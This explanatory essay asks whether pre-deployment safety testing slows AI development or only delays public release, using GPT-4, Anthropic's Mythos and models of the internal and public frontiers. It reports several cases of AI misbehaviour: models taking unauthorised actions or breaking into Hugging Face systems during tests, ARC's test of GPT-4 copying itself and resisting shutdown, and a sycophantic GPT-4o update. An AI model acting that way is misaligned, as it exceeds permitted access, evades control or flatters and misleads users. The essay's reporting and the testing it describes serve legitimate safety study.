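# Whether pre-deployment safety testing slows AI progress or only delays public access

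## The steps between a training run and a public release

In pre-deployment safety testing, an AI developer assesses how dangerous a trained model is before offering it to customers. Testers check whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, how easily users can get around its safeguards, and whether it behaves as its developer intends. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their most capable models this way. Testing a model and fixing any problems found can delay its release by days or months.

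Some people think the months of safety testing before a release slow AI progress. Others think testing delays only public access, because the company keeps training, doing research and using the new model internally. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what happens to a model between the start of its training and its public release.

### The release sequence

A model begins with pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text and other data. Developers can predict some of the results before training ends. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI trained small models with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power ("compute") used for GPT-4 and fitted a curve to their results, L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the final prediction error, C is compute, and c is the error that no amount of compute removes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical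 Report* (2023), the company made its forecast shortly after the full run started, and it proved accurate. OpenAI also predicted success rates on a set of programming problems before training ended, but found other abilities hard to predict. Testers can therefore prepare during a run, but they can't learn much of what they need to know until they have the model itself.

Post-training turns the text predictor into something people can use. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document published with the model, describes the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid workers write sample answers and rank the model's outputs. A second model learns to predict those rankings, and further training then rewards the first model for outputs that the second one scores highly. RLHF changed GPT-4's behaviour more than its ability, and OpenAI reported in its launch announcement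 that it did not improve exam performance. Today, post-training can also keep making a model more capable long after pretraining ends. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the safety group Redwood Research, Buck describes reinforcement learning on a model's written reasoning as very important for capabilities.

Employees may start working with the model before outsiders do. In internal deployment, the company that built a model uses it for its own work beyond testing the model itself, such as writing code, answering support requests or running research experiments. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing this stage, starts from the expectation that companies will deploy the most advanced future systems internally first. Early internal use affects safety as well as speed. METR, an evaluation organisation, pointed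 out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that a test before public release comes too late to catch misuse by staff, or misbehaviour by the model, during internal use. It asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

Safety tests differ in what they look for. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can do harmful things, usually with its safeguards weakened or absent. In red teaming, people attack the model as an adversary would. OpenAI, borrowing the phrase, defines it as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". Alignment tests examine whether the model pursues what its developer wants, including when it could get away with something else. Outside testers may repeat or extend any of this work. The range of tests has grown since 2023. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026)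 works through a November 2026 system card that has separate parts on internal deployment, biological threats, cyber threats, AI self-improvement and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

Developers respond to a bad test result with fixes, which may include retraining the model to refuse certain requests, adding filters that block dangerous exchanges, or watching accounts for signs of abuse. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI concluded from tests that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this made Astra the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of its risk framework, which requires stronger safeguards.

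A developer can also release a model in stages, first to a chosen group of outside users (a limited release) and then to any customer or member of the public (a general release). In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only a limited release. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that the company published a 244-page system card and gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare for the model's hacking abilities.

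In practice these steps overlap. OpenAI began some safety tests of GPT-4 on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Staff may use a model while red teamers are attacking it, and testers have to return to the changed model after each round of fixes. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for external deployment.

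A safety test can delay only the steps that come after it. A test required only before general release doesn't hold up any earlier work, while one required before internal deployment also keeps the model out of employees' hands and out of research on its successors. Checks during development can stop a model from being finished at all. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from a month earlier, presents safeguards as a guide to the pace of development as well as the launch date.

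### Two frontiers and three delays

The internal frontier is the most capable model inside any company on a given date. The public frontier is the most capable model that has had a general release by then. The internal-public gap is the difference between them, measured in months or in capability. A limited release does not change the public frontier. The 2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment* also doesn't count limited releases as public, because access for a few partners misses most of the benefits of public access.

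The word "delay" covers three different events:

- A delay of release moves the date at which customers get a finished model. Anthropic had Mythos in internal use from 24 February 2026 and, when *Beware delaying public deployment* appeared four months later, had still not given it a general release.
- A delay of internal use keeps the developer's own staff from working with the model, for some purposes or for all of them. Anthropic has adopted an experimental version, a 14-day wait before a model that advances the frontier may serve research on improving later models.
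- A delay of the next training run moves the date at which a more capable model can exist. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

Anthropic's two most recent measures, the 14-day wait and the six-week postponement of training, became public together. Lotz (2026) reported both in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejected a halt to AI development but argued for slowing it enough to manage the risks. The company wanted the six weeks mainly to secure the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. A safety concern therefore delayed training, but Lotz does not attribute the postponement to tests on a finished model awaiting release, so the six weeks should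 not be counted as a delay caused by pre-deployment testing.

### GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to its system card, and OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. "Finished training" must refer to pretraining, since OpenAI kept fine-tuning the model for months afterwards. Buck also puts the end of pretraining about seven months before release. The pretraining run may have been much shorter than that gap, since *GPT 4*, a reference page on LifeArchitect, dates the start of training to May 2022.

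OpenAI began recruiting outside experts that August, and eventually engaged more than 50 to test successive versions of GPT-4. Their fields included cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. The system card compares "GPT-4-early", which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions with minimal safety measures, with "GPT-4-launch", the version it released. OpenAI used the experts' findings in automatic tests and further training. It had a copy of GPT-4 grade answers against written rules, and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for disallowed content.

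One of the outside tests concerned loss of control. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) put GPT-4 in a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate tasks to copies of itself. ARC asked whether such a system, given a little money and a cloud computing account, could earn more, set up more copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. The versions ARC tried were ineffective at this, but it could not fine-tune them and never had the final version. OpenAI acknowledged that the launched model could take in more text at once and was, in some cases, better at solving problems, and that a reliable judgement would require testing that version. OpenAI's own staff ran adversarial tests on the launched model on 10 March, four days before its release.

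The remark about ARC's versions also shows that safety was not the only thing to change between August and March, as the model was also becoming a better product. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, said that the company spent about six months after pretraining making GPT-4 both safer and easier to use (Kahn 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*). Some of the feedback came from users of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched only in late November 2022, more than halfway through the wait for GPT-4's release. OpenAI had also hired a head of sales in June 2022, and it built a sales team and courted corporate partners before the launch, according to *OpenAI Gears Up for Business*, which summarises reporting by The Information. At launch, OpenAI disclosed that its employees had been using GPT-4 for support, sales, content moderation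 and programming, but it did not say when they started.

Red teaming, the ARC tests and refusal training were clearly safety work, and the sales team's work clearly was not, but much of the rest served both safety and sales. Training a model to invent fewer facts makes it less dangerous to rely on and more attractive to buy. OpenAI also could not have sold the August model as it stood. OpenAI noted that before post-training the model needed careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions", so even a company with no interest in safety would have spent some time on post-training.

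The testing period, meaning the part of the wait spent on safety tests and the fixes they called for, is therefore shorter than seven months, but nobody outside OpenAI can work out by how much. The system card gives six months of "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration", while *GPT 4* quotes the same passage with eight, which matches the calendar if August and March both count as full months. Both figures cover a period in which safety work took place, but neither shows how much earlier the model would have come out without that work.

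Besides defects in the model, OpenAI worried that a launch would set off a race among developers, with lower safety standards and faster progress, and it named this as one reason for the six months. It hired forecasters with good track records to predict how different launch plans would affect that risk. They expected that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch more quietly would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI did not say whether it changed the date in response, but hiring the forecasters at least shows that it took seriously the idea that the timing of one company's release could affect how fast others move.

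GPT-4 is a clear example of a delayed release. It is much weaker evidence that testing delayed internal use or further training, because staff were using the model before launch and OpenAI did not indicate in its announcement that it had put off another training run. In the winter before launch, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which scored around the bottom 10% on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-4 scored around the top 10%. OpenAI ran the exam on the post-trained model but attributed such results mainly to pretraining, so most of the difference probably existed when pretraining ended in August 2022.

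### What "slower" means

To judge whether testing slows AI progress, the useful comparison is between a developer's actual pace and the pace it would reach with the same staff and chips but less testing or none. Comparing this year's pace with last year's would mislead, since progress can speed up even while testing keeps it slower than it would otherwise be.

The gap between the internal and public frontiers is the number of months from when the internal frontier reaches a given level of capability to when the public frontier reaches it. Suppose testing delays the internal date by s months and the public date by d months. The gap then grows by d − s. If testing delays only public access, s is zero and the gap grows by d. If it slows development as much as release, s equals d, so both frontiers are delayed equally and the gap doesn't change. If testing delays the public date by three months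 and the internal date by two weeks, the gap grows by about two and a half months. Most of the disagreement is about the size of s.

Testing can also delay the developer, the field and the public by different amounts. A developer can fall behind while the field barely slows, because whichever company is ahead sets the internal frontier. Suppose the leader has a two-month lead and testing sets it back three months. If its rivals carry on as before, one of them reaches the next level two months after the leader would have, so the field is delayed by only two months. The leader's lead therefore limits the field's delay, and Amodei wrote in the essay Lotz covered that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This limit doesn't apply when a requirement binds every company at once. The public waits until any company makes a comparable model generally available.

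The internal frontier is harder to measure than the public one. Release dates are public, and anyone with access to a released model can test it on a benchmark, a standard set of problems. For unreleased models, outsiders depend largely on what companies disclose. A gap of the same number of months can also matter more at some times than at others. Buck notes that if AI research speeds up sharply, two months of inside information could be worth far more than now, and the same holds for a two-month gap between the frontiers.

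Testing can delay releases by a fixed amount or by more with each model. If every model reaches the public three months late but the company starts each new run on schedule, the public stays three months behind and sees the same rate of improvement as before. If each run has to wait for tests on the previous model, the delays add up, so losing two weeks per model puts the company ten weeks behind after five models.

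## The case that testing delays only public access

On this view, testing delays the developer little or not at all. Once a model has finished training, the company can use it internally and start on its successor while testers decide whether customers can have access.

### Internal use during the tests

METR argued in January 2025 that a powerful AI model can do harm before its release, which is the main premise of this case. Thieves can steal its weights, employees can misuse it, and the model may pursue unintended goals, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. Company safety policies of the time, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, focused on testing models before release. METR compared these tests with crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices, which suit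 products that mainly endanger the buyer. Testing before release does little to prevent theft and comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use.

METR was writing about danger and drew no conclusion about speed, but its argument applies to speed too. If a test before release can't stop an employee from misusing a new model, it can't stop a colleague from using the same model to write training code. *AI Behind Closed Doors* treats such work as a typical feature of internal deployment. It calls this feature "privileged application", meaning that the company uses the system for high-value work such as automating its own AI research.

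*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the blog AI Futures Notes, connects this to the gap between the AI a company uses internally and the AI available to the public. It describes a loop in which a company uses each AI to develop a more capable one. By the time a dangerous successor comes up for release, the model that helped build it has already shaped its goals, so a safety check at that point comes late. Delaying the release while the loop continues also widens the gap, which the author considers dangerous in itself. The post tentatively recommends against delaying public deployment without also slowing development and internal deployment.

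In the loop the post describes, the company releases each new model to the public before using it internally. If companies did this, delaying a release would also delay research, and the gap would not grow. In the post's real examples, however, internal use comes first. Anthropic used Mythos internally for months before any general release. The author also thinks that US export controls on Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, may have delayed its internal use along with its release but did not delay development.

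### The pipeline model

Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and tests each one for three months. Models finished in months 0, 4 and 8 come out in months 3, 7 and 11. If the tests take six months instead, the same models come out in months 6, 10 and 14. Customers get each model three months later, but they still get three a year, and the models are just as good.

The same idea fits in one line of algebra. Let C(t) be the capability of the internal frontier at time t, P(t) the capability of the public frontier, and d the testing period. Then

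P(t) = C(t − d).

With d constant, the public curve is the internal curve moved to the right by d, and its slope is the same. If internal capability rises by r points a year, so does public capability, and the gap between them stays at r × d points. (Real frontiers move in steps as models arrive, so smooth curves are an approximation.)

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score, and Anthropic computes a version that covers its unreleased models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) used a graph of Anthropic's scores to estimate a recent trend of about 29 points a year. Two unreleased models in the graph scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same date. At that rate, a gap of 1.65 points equals 0.057 of a year (1.65 / 29), or about three weeks of progress.

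The gap between internal use and public release can also be expressed in points. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with guardrails against high-risk requests, on 9 June 2026, according to The Next Web. Staff had begun using Mythos 105 days earlier, a gap of about 8.3 points at 29 points a year.

As with GPT-4, part of such a wait may have nothing to do with testing. If other work and commercial choices add w months, the public curve is C(t − d − w), and abolishing the tests would still leave a gap of r × w. A company might well choose a large w. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5, it also had a model with gold-medal ability in competition mathematics that it would not release for months. The article also argues that a company has every reason to guard an AI that can speed up research if no other company has one,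 and that some important systems may therefore never be released.

### When the pace changes

A constant testing period leaves the public further behind in capability once progress speeds up, because each month of delay then contains more progress.

In a hypothetical case, the internal frontier starts at 100 points and rises by 15 points a year, and testing takes three months. After twelve months, the pace doubles to 30 points a year.

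| Month | Internal frontier | Public frontier | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 107.5 | 103.75 | 3.75 |
| 12 | 115 | 111.25 | 3.75 |
| 13 | 117.5 | 112.5 | 5 |
| 14 | 120 | 113.75 | 6.25 |
| 15 | 122.5 | 115 | 7.5 |
| 18 | 130 | 122.5 | 7.5 |

The gap doubles even though testing takes no longer than before. For the first three months after the change, the public frontier keeps rising at its old rate, so an outsider who can test only released models sees no sign of the change.

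Such a doubling has probably just happened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated the recent pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At those rates, the 3.75-point gap in the example would grow to between 4.9 and 11.25 points. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

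The lag in what outsiders can see also shows up in the data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone looking only at public models could still argue that capability jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise grew at its old rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. dprkay prefers a mixture, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one, but warns that the error bars are very large. A one-off jump widens the gap between internal and public models only until the new model comes out, d months later, whereas a steeper slope widens it for as long as the new pace lasts.

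Public progress can speed up while companies are testing. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. If public releases lagged the companies' own models by a steady three months, the acceleration had reached those internal models by about January. Safety testing also expanded in those years. This is consistent with the pipeline model, but public progress might have accelerated even more without the tests.

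On some scales, the gap between internal and public models is measured as a ratio. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes about half the time. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate of the horizon's growth as 3.3 times a year, and the newer estimate is about 10 times. At the older rate, three months of testing would mean that internal models could handle tasks about 35% longer than public models can (3.3^¼ ≈ 1.35). At the newer rate, the tasks would be about 78% longer.

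### When the testing period grows

If d itself changes over time, the slope of the public curve becomes

P′(t) = C′(t − d) × (1 − d′),

where d′ is the rate at which the testing period lengthens. Suppose it goes from three months to six over the course of a year. Then d′ is 3/12, or 0.25, and the public frontier advances at 75% of the internal pace. With an internal pace of 30 points a year, the public gains 22.5 points that year and the gap goes from 7.5 points to 15. If the testing period then settles at six months, public progress returns to 30 points a year, but the public doesn't get the lost ground back unless testing becomes shorter again. If d′ reached 1, with the testing period lengthening by a month every month, the public frontier would stand still.

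The delay from testing can grow without anyone deciding to lengthen it. Suppose the company in the earlier example, which finishes a model every four months, has testers who need six months per model and can handle only one at a time. Its models come out in months 6, 12, 18 and 24, after waits of 6, 8, 10 and 12 months. The public gets two models a year instead of three, which agrees with the formula, since the wait grows by two months in every six and 1 − ⅓ is ⅔. The company could stop the queue from growing by skipping models and always testing the newest, or by hiring enough testers to work on two models at once.

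Even on the purest version of this view, testing can slow *public* progress for as long as the testing period keeps growing, but it has no effect on C(t).

Rivals limit both the public's wait and the field's delay. If the leader is two months ahead of a rival and tests for four months, while the rival tests for one, the public waits three months rather than four. In general, each company's release comes after the time it trails the leader plus the time it spends testing, and the public's wait is the shortest of these totals.

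### Where the assumptions can fail

In the pipeline model, C(t) does not depend on d under three assumptions: testing doesn't take staff and computers away from research, developing the next AI model requires nothing gained from releasing the current one, and internal use begins before testing ends.

Suppose instead that testing and the resulting fixes take a fraction f of the staff time and computing power that would otherwise go to research, and that progress is proportional to those resources. The internal pace then falls from r to (1 − f) × r. At f = 5%, a frontier that would have risen by 30 points in a year rises by 28.5, which puts it about 18 days behind. This delay grows by the same amount each year, and the public waits through it in addition to the testing period. The gap in points between internal and public models shrinks slightly because both improve more slowly, so a narrow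 gap doesn't prove that testing has little effect on progress.

Testing could slow progress much more if developing the next model depends on releasing the last one. In the extreme case, a company can't begin its next model until it has released the last. If building takes b months and testing takes d, a new model arrives every b + d months rather than every b, and the pace falls to b/(b + d) of what it was. With six months of building and three of testing, the pace falls to two thirds. The most obvious reason development might depend on release is money. Todd observes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue means more to spend on compute, and a model in testing earns nothing from general sale. But a company with older models on sale and money in the bank is far from the extreme case.

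Releasing a model also helps rivals, who can use it in their own research or train on its outputs. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that this may be the biggest drawback of releasing early. Delaying release could therefore slow the field without slowing the company that delays, a possibility the single-company model can't represent. Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its public models for frontier AI research, and if such blocks work, delaying release would slow rivals less.

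The assumption about internal use has the best support, since staff had access to both GPT-4 and Mythos before general release. It is also the easiest to change by policy. If staff had to wait until testing ended, *s* would no longer be zero, but it would probably be well short of *d*, because they could keep working with the previous model and would lose only the new one's extra help. *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further for models nearly able to automate AI research, proposing that companies release them to the public *before* using them for research on their successors. A test that delayed release would then delay that research too. The post acknowledges a drawback, which is that early internal use may help a company judge whether its model is aligned, but it favors learning this in settings with lower stakes than AI research.

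The model also leaves out what happens when a test goes badly. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks in 2026 after two incidents. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described OpenAI's decision to pause parts of its work on Astra as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Events during testing did affect development in these cases, but they are exceptions to the view rather than a refutation of it, since the companies were reacting to particular incidents and most tests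 don't lead to one.

### The case for testing anyway

Testing can protect the public even if it delays only public access, so accepting this argument doesn't require dropping the tests. METR said in the same 2025 post that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks or knowledge of weapons of mass destruction spreading widely. It called such testing probably necessary, though not sufficient on its own, and did not want companies to stop. It emphasized forecasting, earlier tests, internal monitoring and disclosure because companies neglected them more.

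*Beware delaying public deployment* is more doubtful that delaying public access is a good trade. It argues that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, has an unclear effect over roughly one to five years, and is likely to be harmful beyond that, partly because a wider range of defenders can prepare for a model once it is public. Permanently keeping the public well behind might give selected defenders a lasting advantage, but it would be expensive and require discipline, and a later jump in public capability could catch society unprepared.

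The post also includes a reply to its own argument, that delaying release may be a step towards delaying internal use or development. The author finds this very possible, depending on the particulars, and asks people who support release delays for that reason to admit it, at least to themselves. For example, a company that already has testers and tests can run the tests earlier, as METR wanted.

Anthropic's measures of November 2026 come closest to an example. The company adopted the 14-day wait and postponed pretraining, which *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported as a move from November to January. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It adopted all three kinds of delay at about the same time, but that doesn't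 show that one led to another. Amodei's outline for legislation also lists "testing and auditing" and speed limits on recursive self-improvement as separate principles. The internal delay is also small so far. Even if all 14 days counted as lost development time, they would offset less than a seventh of a wait like the 105 days between the first internal use of Mythos and the release of Fable 5.

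## The case that testing slows the developer too

People who think testing also slows the developer make two main arguments. The first is that tests and fixes use staff and computers that could have gone to research. The second is that a company that holds a model back loses what it would have learned from users, as well as revenue.

### Staff and computing power

Someone has to build each safety test, run the model through it, often many times, and interpret the results, and this work is getting more expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that tests of security skills need more and more computing, which is making good ones unaffordable. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it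 responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Fifty would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, a lot for a small evaluator but little next to what a leading developer spends on chips.

Outside testers also told Axios that they were getting less time with each model, in some cases days instead of weeks, and that they often had to share one connection with a usage cap. A developer that gives testers a few days and little computing power loses very little research. The article is therefore better evidence that thorough testing would slow a developer's research than that current testing slows it much. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testers get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. A legal duty to test thoroughly could slow developers a good deal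 more.

Developers don't publish how they divide their computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers should, and give a sample disclosure with hypothetical figures.

| Use of computing | Share in the example |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
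| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If all of the "other research" were safety testing and the company could switch it to capability research, capability research's share of computing would rise from 64% to 68%. Testing would therefore be taking 4/68, or about 6%, of the computing that capability research could have had. If progress is proportional to computing, that is about three weeks of progress lost per year. Adding the safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse, raises the share to 8/72, or 11%, and the loss to about six weeks. But classifiers run mostly after release, as customers use the model, so little of their share belongs to the testing period.

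Even the lower figure could be too high or too low. Not all research outside capabilities is testing, but the 64% could include some of a real company's testing, because Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also serves safety.

There is a real case that testing slows the developer by taking up staff. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that they came from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). Dozens of others had already left those teams indefinitely in the preceding months. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the new group includes several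 of the company's most senior capability leads.

A company in a close race is unlikely to take senior people off its core teams unless it has to, so Anthropic's reassignments are good evidence that safety work competes with capability research for staff. They are weaker evidence about testing before release, because the staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and some of that work would be necessary even if Anthropic never released another model. For example, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company is replacing outside software with its own code to make its model weights harder to steal. The safeguards work is the most closely connected to testing. Anthropic's pause in general releases was to last until its misuse classifiers improved, and improving them is the kind of fix that ends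 a testing period.

Adding staff can also shorten the public's wait without reducing the labor diverted from research. If a fix takes 300 person-months and the work can be divided evenly, 50 people need six months and 100 people need three. The larger team gets the model to the public three months sooner, but either team takes 300 person-months away from research. The length of a testing period is therefore a poor measure of how much research labor the developer loses.

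### When a shared resource holds research back

Taking staff or chips away from research slows it only to the extent that research depends on them. A common model makes the pace of research proportional to S^a × K^(1−a), where S is research staff, K is computing, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much depends on staff. If a company moves 10% of its researchers to testing and leaves its computing alone, the pace falls by about 5% when a is 0.5, but by only 2% when a is 0.2. Moving staff therefore slows research only a little if chips are the main limit. The formula counts all researchers equally, though, and losing senior capability leads would probably slow research more than losing most other researchers.

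Testing can also delay the next project if both need the same people. If the only team able to start the next training run spends two weeks on tests, the run starts two weeks late, but it can start on time if a separate team does the tests. A company can hire and train such a team over a few years, so a shortage of testers should slow research less in the long run than in the first months after the company decides to test more.

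People whose main project stops usually have something else to do. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research while it postponed its pretraining run. In a footnote quoted by Rojas, Amodei wrote that this would recover "some (but far from all) of the delay". Researchers waiting for test results can also run other experiments, though these may be less valuable than the work they had planned.

Some test work also improves models. In 2022, after two years of selling access to its models, OpenAI concluded that basic safety research significantly benefited their commercial usefulness. A hard test of hacking ability also helps a team trying to make a model good at security. The technology company Cisco built one for its own security models because, Axios reports, it had no better way to measure what they could do. A company in this position would have paid for part of the testing anyway, so only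 the rest is a cost of safety. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, however, does little for its capability.

### Iterative deployment

The second argument is that a company learns from releasing a model. Under its policy of "iterative deployment", OpenAI releases a series of gradually more capable systems and uses the experience with each to improve the next. *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, contrasts this with OpenAI's earlier view that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) would arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, a developer should practise for the leap by treating present systems with more caution than their abilities seem to require, which is why OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2. If progress is continuous, a developer can learn how to make the next system safe by watching how people use the current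 one. OpenAI concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI had some experience to support this. It began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020, and two years later it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. It had also found weaknesses in existing tests.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in the 2025 statement. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the statement pushed OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Someone can accept that a company learns from releases and still think it should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

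Iterative deployment is mainly a safety policy, but it can also cause a late release to slow development. If the safeguards for the next model depend on how customers use the current one, releasing the current model late delays those safeguards, and a company that refuses to proceed without them has to slow down.

### How use becomes training data

User data can also improve a model directly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user ratings enter the training of ChatGPT's models. As with GPT-4, reinforcement learning rewards a model for responses that score highly. The scores combine signals of whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the last of these, OpenAI can use ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

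Conversations give a developer more information than ratings do. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* asked consumer users to let the company train on their chats and coding sessions and keep the data for five years. Anthropic expected this to make later models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. The change did not apply to business plans or to software that connects to Claude directly, so it excluded much professional use.

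Researchers have also found ways to train models on conversations that nobody has rated. A user who replies "no, I meant the other file" shows what was wrong with the last answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that shows the model the user's next message, then trains it towards the answer it would have given if it had seen that message first. The method made models better at following instructions without weakening their other abilities. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reported that training on users' comments improved performance on reasoning and other tasks.

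Neither result required releasing a new model. The first came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with earlier ChatGPT models, and the second from a fixed set of conversations. A developer still testing its newest model usually has older ones on the market, and it keeps learning from their users what people want and where models fail.

The developer lacks data on how people react to the *new* model, which some training methods need. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain why in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Their company, Cursor, makes a code editor that suggests the programmer's next edit. Their training method uses the rewards a model's actions earn to estimate how to change the model, and the estimate holds only for the version that took those actions. After each update, they have to release the new version to users to get valid data for the next one.

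### Measured gains from live use

Coding tools offer the clearest measurements, because programmers accept or reject suggestions all day. In September 2025, Cursor's suggestion model, Tab, was handling over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

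0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making suggestions only when it expects users to accept at least a quarter of them. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted 28% more of those it made. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) shows that the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Users saw far fewer bad suggestions, but the figures don't show that Tab had become a better programmer.

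Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from live sessions, updates the model, tests it and puts it back into use. In a comparison on live users, edits by the improved model were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are useful for a product with many users, but small compared with the difference between one generation of models and the next.

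Meta's results with social chatbots were larger. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of a model that Meta refined with data from staff and from users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long trials between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight newly deployed versions increased engagement, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. However, people can use a chatbot more even if it hasn't become more capable.

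Some researchers expect much more from live use. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that training on prepared tasks eventually stops helping, because nobody can prepare tasks as varied as the ones real users bring. It concludes that models will have to learn while in service. If so, delaying a release will slow developers more in future than it does now. The argument is plausible, but the gains measured so far from live use are mostly in how well a model suits its users.

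Companies pay for such data. In April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, made a deal with Cursor. Tech Brew's *Deal or no deal* (2026) listed things that xAI could not easily build internally, including feedback and usage signals and access to a large base of programmers. By June, Elon Musk was buying Cursor for $60 billion, and Semafor expected its data to help Grok catch up at coding. The price covers the whole business, so it doesn't show what the data alone is worth. Many of Cursor's customers were also using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which again suggests that a developer can get valuable data without releasing its own newest model.

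### When user feedback made a model worse

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree too much. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

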